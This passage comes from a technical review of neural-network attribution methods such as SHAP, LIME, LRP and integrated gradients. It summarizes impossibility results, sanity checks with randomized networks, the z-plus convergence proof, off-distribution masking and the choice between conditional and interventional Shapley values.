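|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B get the same score, although A is rising at the actual input and B is falling. A and C are identical for every x above 1, but their scores differ because the functions differ at the baseline. A positive score therefore does not mean that increasing x would increase the output, and a score of zero does not mean that x has no effect.

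The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behavior near the actual input and any score, then change the function outside that neighborhood until the feature receives the chosen score. For several features, they build the model as a sum of one-feature functions, and the explainer's linearity lets them adjust each function separately.

Now suppose that a user tries to distinguish two kinds of behavior, such as rising and falling, by any rule that looks only at the scores. Let the specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of recognizing the first kind, and the sensitivity its worst-case chance of recognizing the second. The theorem states that

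specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. This result requires a baseline that includes inputs outside the neighborhood and a class of possible models rich enough to contain the bent functions. Moderately large ReLU networks are rich enough.

A worst-case theorem does not show whether networks trained on real data have the same problem, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which way a small change to a feature would move the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method did about as poorly as guessing, but each feature was a single pixel,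 and few people need to know how slightly brightening one pixel would change the output.

They also proved an average-case result for functions of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is random. This family is too simple for the main theorem to apply, but for suitable baselines, a complete and linear score and the slope still have opposite signs at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time.

SHAP's score of 1 for function A correctly describes how the output at 2 differs from the output at 0. The error is to read that score as the effect of small changes in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues found this error in a study of cancer trials, where the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

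They propose testing the model directly on a narrower question. To learn whether a feature matters near its current value, the user can change it and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when a feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random trials have at least a 92% chance of detecting it. For ten features changed together, the number of trials needed rises to roughly 20,000, because it grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct testing is therefore practical for checking a specific suspicion, but not for searching a long prompt for every combination of words that might matter.

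### What the theorem means for LIME and LRP

The theorem does not formally cover LIME, which lacks the two properties. LIME's scores depend on how it alters the input. The version in these experiments added small random changes to each feature, so it roughly measured the slope and could distinguish A from B. The usual version removes features. With one feature, it can only compare f(2) with f(0), so an unpenalized fit gives the three functions scores of 1, 1 and 0, the same as SHAP.

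Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss LRP, and their definitions do not fit it. They treat an attribution as depending only on the function, the input and the baseline, but LRP also depends on how the network implements the function, and it has no explicit baseline. When relevance is conserved, it also sums to the output rather than to a difference from a baseline.

LRP can still fail in the same way. The basic rule, with biases included, equals gradient times input and gives the three functions scores of 2, −2 and 2. It correctly separates A from B and treats A and C alike, but the scores do not add up to the output. A rule that conserves relevance exactly and assigns none to the biases must give the only input the whole output, which is 1 for all three functions. Such a rule cannot distinguish a rising function from a falling one, so at least in this example, LRP's central requirement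 of conservation removes the information the user wanted.

How much the result matters for text depends on what the user wants to know. The theorem covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values. If the user asks only about a word's presence or absence, the feature has two values, which leaves no intermediate values where the proof could change the function. But if the user wants to know how the model would have responded to a different word, there are thousands of alternatives, and a single score for the original word cannot describe the effect of each.

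### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Another impossibility result is about features that carry much the same information, which statisticians call collinear. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values. They define three desirable properties:

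- Faithful: if one feature has a higher score than another in a given model, the ranking puts it first.
- Stable: the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in the previous theorem.)

They prove that no ranking can have all three when features are collinear. Suppose that x1 and x2 are almost always equal, and that two training runs produce the models

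0.8·x1 + 0.2·x2 and 0.2·x1 + 0.8·x2.

Suppose two models make nearly identical predictions, but x1 matters more in the first and x2 in the second. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them. The proof assumes only that training can produce two models with opposite orders, which is known as the Rashomon property. It doesn't depend on how the scores are calculated, so it applies to LRP, LIME and SHAP once someone combines their scores into an overall ranking.

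Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their main example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Over 20 training runs, SHAP can rank income first about half the time. US lenders must give applicants the main reasons for a refusal, so the stated reason could depend on the random seed used in training.

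It is less clear how different two features' true effects must be before their order is stable. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differed by 0.2, the order flipped 48% of the time in one set of results and never in another.

The theorem also does not show that an explanation of one fixed model is wrong. If the first model above rejects an applicant, x1 did count for more, whatever another training run would have produced. Caraker and colleagues agree that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. The result is a more serious problem for an auditor judging a lender's training procedure, or a scientist trying to learn which factors matter in the world.

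One response is to score collinear features as a group. When x1 and x2 both equal 1, each model above gives the pair a total of 1, however it divides that total. A refusal notice that names income and the debt ratio together would not change with the seed.

Caraker and colleagues also propose averaging SHAP scores over many training runs and reporting a tie when two features are equally important on average. In simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated pairs changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. Training that many copies is feasible for a credit model but not for a large language model. The average can also misdescribe the deployed model, which may rely almost entirely on income. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own scores with a warning that the ranking is unstable.

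### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analyzed the scans with methods that were standard at the time. They found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. They had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to match by chance.

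*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models is open to similar errors. In its demonstration, a BERT language model with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for multiple tests, some of this untrained model's activations appear to correlate with whether a review is positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, also predicts the sentiment better than chance. For attribution, the paper relies on earlier experiments in which heatmaps still looked plausible after researchers randomized a network's weights.

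A sensible-looking heatmap of an untrained network can be faithful, because the network still computes something that the heatmap may describe correctly. But it is a mistake to treat a sensible-looking heatmap as evidence of what a trained network has learned. For example, lesions stand out from the rest of the retina, so an untrained network's heatmap might highlight them. If it did, highlighted lesions in a trained network's heatmap would not be evidence that training had taught the network to recognize disease.

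The remedy that the paper proposes is a null hypothesis, which here means the assumption that a network with random weights would produce equally good results. The researcher chooses a measure of success, such as the correlation between the attribution scores and the measured effects of changing the inputs. They compute it for the trained network and for B random ones, and then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

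If none of 20 random networks does as well, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, the p-value rises to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random networks. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random networks. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and remains after a pass through random layers. These experiments tested probes, not attribution methods, so they show why comparison with random networks matters but not whether LRP, LIME or SHAP would pass the same test.

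The paper also calls for error bars. LIME and KernelSHAP draw random masks, so a user can repeat the calculation with new masks and report how much the scores vary. LRP returns the same scores every time, but they are still uncertain because they depend on the choice of rule. In the two-input network, the basic rule ranked x2 first and the z-plus rule ranked x1 first, so error bars for LRP would need to include the variation between reasonable rules.

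Error bars do not help when several explanations fit the evidence equally well. The paper describes a system in which two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. If the input is 1, removing either component alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. More ordinary inputs and outputs would not distinguish the two explanations, but a researcher can do so by setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation based on B alone. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation based on A alone. Without such an experiment, the evidence supports at most the claim that either component is enough.

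## Do relevance scores reflect the whole network?

If a heatmap explains a network's output, it should change when the network does. A heatmap that stays the same while the output becomes meaningless can't help anyone debug the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps change by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down to the input. They compared the heatmap with the original at each stage. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest unchanged.

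In another version of the test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the new labels. This network did no better than chance on new images. If its heatmaps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps can't explain what the correctly trained network learned about how images relate to labels.

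The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed the weight test because its heatmaps hardly changed. Gradient times input gave a mixed result. When the researchers randomized the upper layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, the outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmap because multiplying by the image preserves its shapes. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost at once. This change could easily be missed by eye. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a simple edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked much like some of the heatmaps.

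### Why z-plus heatmaps ignore the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the weight test on several LRP rules and found that z-plus fails it. They also proved why. Because z-plus uses only positive contributions, the shares for a whole layer form a matrix Z with no negative entries. Propagating relevance from the output to the input means multiplying by one such matrix per layer:

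R(input) = Z1 · Z2 · … · Zn · R(output)

A small network with two neurons in every layer shows the problem. Suppose the first neuron in each layer passes 0.8 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.2 to the second, while the second neuron passes 0.3 to the first and 0.7 to the second. In the top layer, one neuron stands for "cat" and the other for "dog". The table shows how one unit of relevance from each is distributed as it moves down the layers.

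| Layers passed | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.300, 0.700) |
| 2 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.450, 0.550) |
| 3 | (0.650, 0.350) | (0.525, 0.475) |
| 10 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.599, 0.401) |

Each layer halves the difference between the two explanations, so after ten layers they are practically the same. Every row conserves relevance exactly, so checking conservation would not reveal the problem.

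The general proof has a simple geometric form. The columns of Z1 are vectors without negative entries, and together they span a cone. Multiplying by Z2 replaces each column with a weighted sum of the old ones, and since no weight is negative, the new columns lie inside the old cone. Every further layer narrows the cone, until only a single direction c remains. The product is then a rank-one matrix, which means that all its columns are multiples of the same vector:

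Z1 · Z2 · … · Zn → c · γᵀ

The result is c · (γᵀv), a multiple of c, for any starting relevance v at the output. Software rescales heatmaps before displaying them, so the size of the multiple is lost too. The direction of c depends mainly on the layers nearest the input, because the cone starts from the columns of Z1. The later layers, which determine whether the answer is "cat" or "dog", therefore have almost no influence on the heatmap.

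The theorem requires that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. In a convolutional layer, units that are far apart share no inputs, so the heatmap converges more slowly across the whole image. The theorem also assumes infinitely many layers, but real networks have perhaps 16 or 50, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated convergence with random non-negative matrices of roughly the sizes found in VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product pointed in the same direction to within the computer's rounding error.

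Negative shares keep the explanations from converging. If the two neurons in the example passed down (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the total relevance would stay the same, but the difference between the explanations would triple at each layer instead of halving.

### The cat, the dog and the rules that escape

For one photograph, Sixt and colleagues used z-plus to explain two of VGG-16's outputs, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They scaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The L1 norm of the difference, a standard measure of its total size, was 0.000371, so the explanations for the cat and the dog would have looked the same to a user.

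They repeated the comparison on 200 images, explaining the correct class and then a random one. They used SSIM to score how similar the two explanations looked, with 1 meaning identical. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The researchers also fed pairs of random relevance vectors into the top of each network and measured how closely the vectors aligned as they passed down through the layers. With z-plus, they became almost perfectly aligned even in a six-layer network.

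| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic | Does not converge |
| z-plus | Converges fastest |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Converges |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Converges less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50; noisy |
| Basic in fully connected layers, alpha-beta in convolutional ones | Escapes partly on VGG-16, not on ResNet-50 |

Among the methods that change how scores are passed backward, only DeepLIFT avoided convergence completely. It compares activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the missing negative relevance causes the convergence.

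The mixed rules matter most in practice. On VGG-16, the basic rule in the top layers can make one region of the image brighter for "cat" and another for "dog", but the details within each region come from the alpha-beta rule and are the same for both classes. In Sixt and Landgraf's example, the final convolutional layer has an 8-by-8 output, so the layers above it can only change the brightness on an 8-by-8 grid. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer after its convolutions, and an averaging step sends the same signal to every location, so mixing the rules helps much less.

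*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already observed that LRP's heatmaps did not distinguish between classes, and proposed subtracting the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the chosen one. Sixt and colleagues reply that this magnifies a tiny difference between two nearly identical maps and does not fix the convergence. They suggest that few people had noticed the problem because most images in the usual datasets contain one main object, and because a user who sees a strange heatmap can always blame the network.

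*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tested ten methods on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as cubes and spheres. Z-plus was good at highlighting the object that the question was about, which seemed to contradict the claim that its heatmaps depend only on the early layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network and compared 1,000 z-plus heatmaps for the correct answer, for a wrong answer, and for a different question. The heatmaps changed with the question but looked the same for the correct and wrong answers. The network attaches an encoding of the question to each pair of image locations before its later layers process them, so z-plus can find the right object without using those layers. Retraining only the last layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube" would not change the heatmap.

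### What this means for language models

The rank-one theorem does not apply to the epsilon rule, the usual form of LRP for language models. The rule's constant shrinks all of a neuron's messages by the same factor without changing their signs, so the matrices keep their negative entries and the cone does not shrink to a single direction. Arras and colleagues note that the epsilon rule works well on language, whereas convolutional image models tend to need other rules. In recent work on transformers, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements the rule as gradient times input with modified gradients, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses it together with AttnLRP.

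This argument is mathematical, because Sixt and colleagues ran their experiments only on image classifiers. It also removes only one reason for distrust. The theorem doesn't apply to gradient times input either, yet that method did barely better than chance when Achtibat and colleagues tested it on LLaMA 2. Adapting LRP to a language model by keeping only positive shares at every layer could bring the problem back.

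### Is the randomization test fair?

Several of LRP's developers answered the criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which begins with two kinds of test that favor different methods. The first test used three classifiers and replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred ones. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP found patches that mattered much more to the output than those found by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. But the gradient-based methods do best in the second kind of test, which randomizes the network's weights.

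Binder and colleagues argue that part of the reason is the way the randomization test scores heatmaps. SSIM multiplies two terms, one of which is

(2·σAB + C) / (σA² + σB² + C),

where σA² and σB² are the variances of the two heatmaps within a patch, σAB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two heatmaps of pure noise have an expected covariance of zero, so this term is close to its minimum and the test counts them as very different. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an unfair advantage.

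They also argue that a network with random upper layers is still partly the same network. Many image classifiers have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized a single late layer in one such network, ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP relevance passing through the randomized layer changed a great deal, but the larger part passing through the skip connection did not. A faithful heatmap should hardly change if the output has hardly changed.

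Something similar happens without skip connections. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues proved that if every activation in one group is at least K times larger than every activation in another group of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total, the weak group's total exceeds it with a probability of at most

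1/2 − arctan(K)/π.

For K = 10 this is about 3%. A heatmap that still highlights the same bright features after randomization may thus be correct.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change, and Binder and colleagues conclude no more than that. They still accept the test as a check of whether randomization affects an explanation at all. But these reasons don't answer the criticism of the z-plus rule. Their demonstration on VGG-16 used the gamma rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule above them, a combination the theorem doesn't cover. The cat and dog heatmaps also came from one trained network with nothing randomized, so neither noise nor leftover structure can explain their similarity. Shared strong activations would explain why two classes have similar heatmaps, but hardly why the heatmaps are almost identical.

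A heatmap can be unrelated to the class and still do well when researchers blur the highlighted patches. If a photograph contains one main object, the features that activate the early layers most will usually belong to it, and blurring them will lower the score for the correct class. The weakness becomes apparent only when the image contains evidence for several classes, or when the user asks about a class other than the obvious one.

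Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images instead. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each picture contains only a digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, which would make their heatmaps look alike even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the right heatmap should differ from a random network's. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture held a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In a third, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.

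Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now passed. In the espresso example, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad, although they agree that nobody should debug a network with heatmaps that don't depend on it.

Their experiments show that a method can fail the test because of the task. But they tried only the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, and they judged the results from example heatmaps. Their trained and random networks also differ in the early layers, so even a method that ignored the later layers could pass. Neither reply overturns Sixt and colleagues' finding that, for deep image classifiers, pure z-plus heatmaps don't explain the choice between classes. A user can check any other rule on a particular network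 by comparing its heatmaps for two different answers to the same input.

### One function, two explanations

Even a rule that uses every layer can violate implementation invariance, which means it can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues showed in 2017 that LRP does this when the networks differ only in how their ReLUs are arranged. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products also violates implementation invariance.

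One example is y = x1·x2·x3, which equals 24 at the input (2, 3, 4). AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, then x3 gets 12, and x1 and x2 get 6 each. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), then x1 gets 12, and x2 and x3 get 6 each.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
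| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Shapley values | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Setting any input to zero makes the output zero, so leave-one-out gives each input the full 24, and Shapley values with a zero baseline split it equally. AttnLRP's equal shares match the Shapley values for two factors but not for three.

The same ambiguity arises in linear attention, which omits softmax, so (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal. You et al. trained a small linear attention network on MNIST and computed it in both orders with the same weights. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out each gave the same scores in both orders. But their scores had a correlation of −0.37 with each other, so two methods can both be invariant to the order of computation and still disagree.

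Defenders of LRP could fairly say that its scores should depend on the implementation when two networks have learned different ways to compute the same thing. That defense is weak here, because the weights are the same and a programmer may choose the order of multiplication only to save time. In standard attention, softmax sits between the two products and prevents this particular regrouping, so the experiment does not show how much the problem affects ordinary language models. You et al. suggest treating a larger part of the attention layer as one unit. In the three-factor example, this would give each factor a third of the relevance and remove the ambiguity.

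### Should relevance match leave-one-out?

You et al. then compared LRP with leave-one-out on BERT, fine-tuned to classify short film-review sentences (SST) and whole reviews (IMDB). They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also ran a deletion test, in which methods score higher when they better separate important tokens from unimportant ones.

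| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants, agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on the slope of softmax at the actual input. Removing a token can be too large a change for that slope to predict. When they switched to constant weights one layer at a time, agreement improved most in the middle and later layers. But the constant weights, which come from Ali et al., bypass both softmax and the split between attention weights and values, so we can't tell from this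 comparison which of the two causes the error. On IMDB, the two methods score almost the same, at 0.25 and 0.26. You et al. think the reason may be that features in longer texts are more correlated.

The experiments are limited because BERT is small and old by current standards, and it classifies these reviews instead of writing text. Masking a token may also create an off-distribution input, in which case leave-one-out partly measures the effect of the mask itself.

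The table gives another reason to doubt leave-one-out as the standard. In the deletion test, leave-one-out scores below both versions of LRP, and on IMDB its score is less than half of theirs. This is probably because long reviews repeat themselves, and leave-one-out gives a low score to any word if another word makes the same point. The verb-agreement test by Arras and colleagues also ranked AttnLRP above constant weights on BERT, while ranking them by agreement with leave-one-out gives the opposite order. However, BERT was choosing a verb form in the verb-agreement test, not judging a review.

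Leave-one-out is the right standard for finding out how the output would change if a particular word were missing. LRP's correlation with it, about 0.25, is far too low for LRP to replace masking the word and running the model again. But leave-one-out can't show which words together produced the output, because it removes only one word at a time.

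## Do altered inputs show how a model treats real ones?

LIME and SHAP estimate a word's contribution from the model's outputs when words are removed. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) point out that LIME's altered texts lack half their words on average, so few of them resemble anything a person would write. These texts are off-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, but the explanation still depends on the model's outputs for them.

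This can go wrong with a negated sentence. Two hypothetical film-review classifiers give identical outputs for every complete sentence and differ only on the fragment "The film was not". The table gives each classifier's probability of "positive" with and without the words "not" and "bad".

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| The film was not bad | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The film was bad | 0.1 | 0.1 |
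| The film was not | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The film was | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of "not" | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value of "bad" | 0.15 | −0.05 |

A linear surrogate that weights all four texts equally gives the same scores. They make "bad" appear to support a positive review in classifier A and count against one in B, even though the two classifiers give the same outputs on real reviews. LIME's proximity kernel reduces the influence of fragments, but by default a sentence that has lost half its words still gets about half the weight of the original.

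*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives a similar example for images. If a classifier tends to label pictures with many random black pixels "dog", then blacking out pixels in a photograph of a dog partly measures this tendency. People can also deliberately build models for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

Masking can reasonably be defended on the grounds that when someone removes a word from a trained model's input and the output falls, the removal caused the fall, however strange the remaining text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept this but argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. They describe a model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary.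 Masking any of these words leaves only the mask symbol, which never appeared in the dictionary. The model's output for that symbol, and therefore every word's score, depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights.

Their remedy is to add a masked copy of each example to the training data, keeping only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This made the models much more robust to masking and lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. It is a good solution for developers, but it doesn't help outsiders who can only query a finished model, and they need model-agnostic methods most.

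Explanations based on broken text can still be correct. LIME, for example, correctly showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on header words such as "Posting". A model that responds to single words will often respond to them in a fragment too. The explanation is more likely to mislead when the meaning depends on several words together, as with negation.

### Sampling noise and kernel width

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same input give different scores. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that, when LIME's tabular version explains a linear model, this noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of altered inputs. Halving it takes four times as many altered inputs. This noise is the easiest of LIME's errors to detect and reduce.

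A poor surrogate can still produce scores that hardly vary. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations, and fit as R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Their neural decision tree starts as an ordinary tree, which they convert into a small neural network and then adjust by gradient descent.

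| Dataset | Linear, stability | Linear, fit | Neural tree, stability | Neural tree, fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.999 | 0.297 | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| Breast cancer | 0.997 | 0.527 | 0.991 | 0.785 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.980 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 0.577 |
| Ames house prices | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.990 | 0.713 |

On the California data, the linear surrogate gave nearly the same explanation every time but missed most of the network's behavior. The neural tree fitted better on all eight datasets except Ames. However, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured fit on the altered inputs. A surrogate that imitates a network more closely on unrealistic inputs may be no better a guide to realistic ones, so using the neural tree does not address the off-distribution problem.

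The width of LIME's proximity kernel causes a subtler error. For tabular data, LIME divides each feature's values into four bins and records whether each altered value stays in the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the scores that this procedure approaches for a linear model as the sample grows. Features that the model ignores get zero, as they should. For the others, their formula is equivalent to

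score = slope × (weighted average of the feature inside the bin − weighted average outside it).

The slope is the model's coefficient for the feature, and the weights come from the kernel. If the two averages are equal, the feature drops out of the explanation, however steep its slope. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, a slope of 10 and a value of 0.5 in the input. Its bin runs from 0 to 0.67, and its score depends on the kernel width as follows.

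| Kernel width | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.1 |
| 0.69 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 |

In Garreau and von Luxburg's demonstration, the model was 10·x1 − 10·x2, and it ignored eight other features. At a width of 1, the scores of x1 and x2 were about 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, x2 disappeared from the explanation.

Their analysis measures distance between the actual values. LIME's default setting instead counts how many features have changed bins, so a value's position within its bin doesn't affect its weight. With this setting, the width cannot make a feature of a linear model vanish in this way. Garreau and von Luxburg examined the default version in a second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). They again found sensible scores for linear models, but potentially misleading artifacts for models that divide the inputs into regions, as decision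 trees do. For text, the width matters even with the default distance, as Mardaoui and Garreau's example showed.

### Removing a feature that other features predict

Altering correlated features separately creates combinations that don't exist, such as a 20-year-old loan applicant with 30 years in the same job. Whether a Shapley explainer does this depends on how it fills in the features it removes. Interventional removal, which KernelSHAP normally uses, ignores correlations and takes the missing values from anyone in the data. Conditional removal preserves correlations, so a 20-year-old gets a short employment history. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley attribution.

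Both choices can mislead, even with two features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) considers a model that returns x1 and ignores x2, on data where both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. We add a second model, x1 + 4·x1·(1 − x2), which gives the same outputs on these data. The table shows the scores of x1 and x2 at the input (1, 1).

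| Model | Respecting correlations | Ignoring correlations |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) |
| x1 + 4·x1·(1 − x2) | (0.25, 0.25) | (1.5, −1) |

If the explainer accounts for correlations, x2 gets half the credit in the first model because knowing x2 is enough to predict x1, even though the model never uses x2. If the explainer ignores correlations, x2 gets a score of −1 in the second model. That score comes entirely from the input (1, 0), which never occurs and for which the model returns 5.

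Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22 and add that respecting correlations makes the scores depend on which features the analyst lists. For example, the two-input network from the first section had Shapley values of 0.5 for x1 and 2.5 for x2. If the data also include an exact copy of x2, so that knowing either copy reveals the other, the score of x1 rises to 0.67 even though the model's behavior is the same. Each copy of x2 gets 1.17, for a combined 2.33. Respecting correlations is also difficult in practice, because with d features the explainer needs a separate distribution for each of the 2^d sets of known features.

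Janzing and colleagues argue for ignoring correlations between inputs, because a program's inputs cause its output regardless of what causes what in the outside world, and setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged. An input that the program never uses should therefore get no credit.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) presents the opposite case. The researchers generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features followed the opposite value, which made these points outliers. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the first five features the five highest scores. When the explainer ignored correlations, a quarter of the explanations failed this test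 at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Respecting correlations produced far fewer errors. The explainer that ignored correlations mixed features from different points, which created new outliers of the kind it was supposed to explain. The test assumes that the model detects outliers by the same pattern the researchers used to create them, which its perfect accuracy suggests but doesn't prove.

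Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a reply to Kumar and colleagues, that the right choice depends on the question. They trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, then replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that ignored correlations. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a score that ignores correlations equals the change in output from setting the feature to its average. The ranking may be less useful to applicants, who often can't change one fact about their finances without changing others.

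Their second experiment used gene activity in leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The ranking that respected correlations found more of the 40 because it gave credit to related genes that the model had left out. Chen and colleagues got similar results much faster by ignoring correlations but switching to a kind of regression that itself spreads weight over related genes. They are right that a scientist studying genes and an applicant refused a loan need different scores. But someone who asks about a model usually wants to know how it uses its features on realistic inputs, and neither method shows exactly that.

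Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise. Their method, ManifoldShap, fills in the missing features without regard to correlations but discards unrealistic combinations before averaging. The value of a set S of known features becomes

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z],

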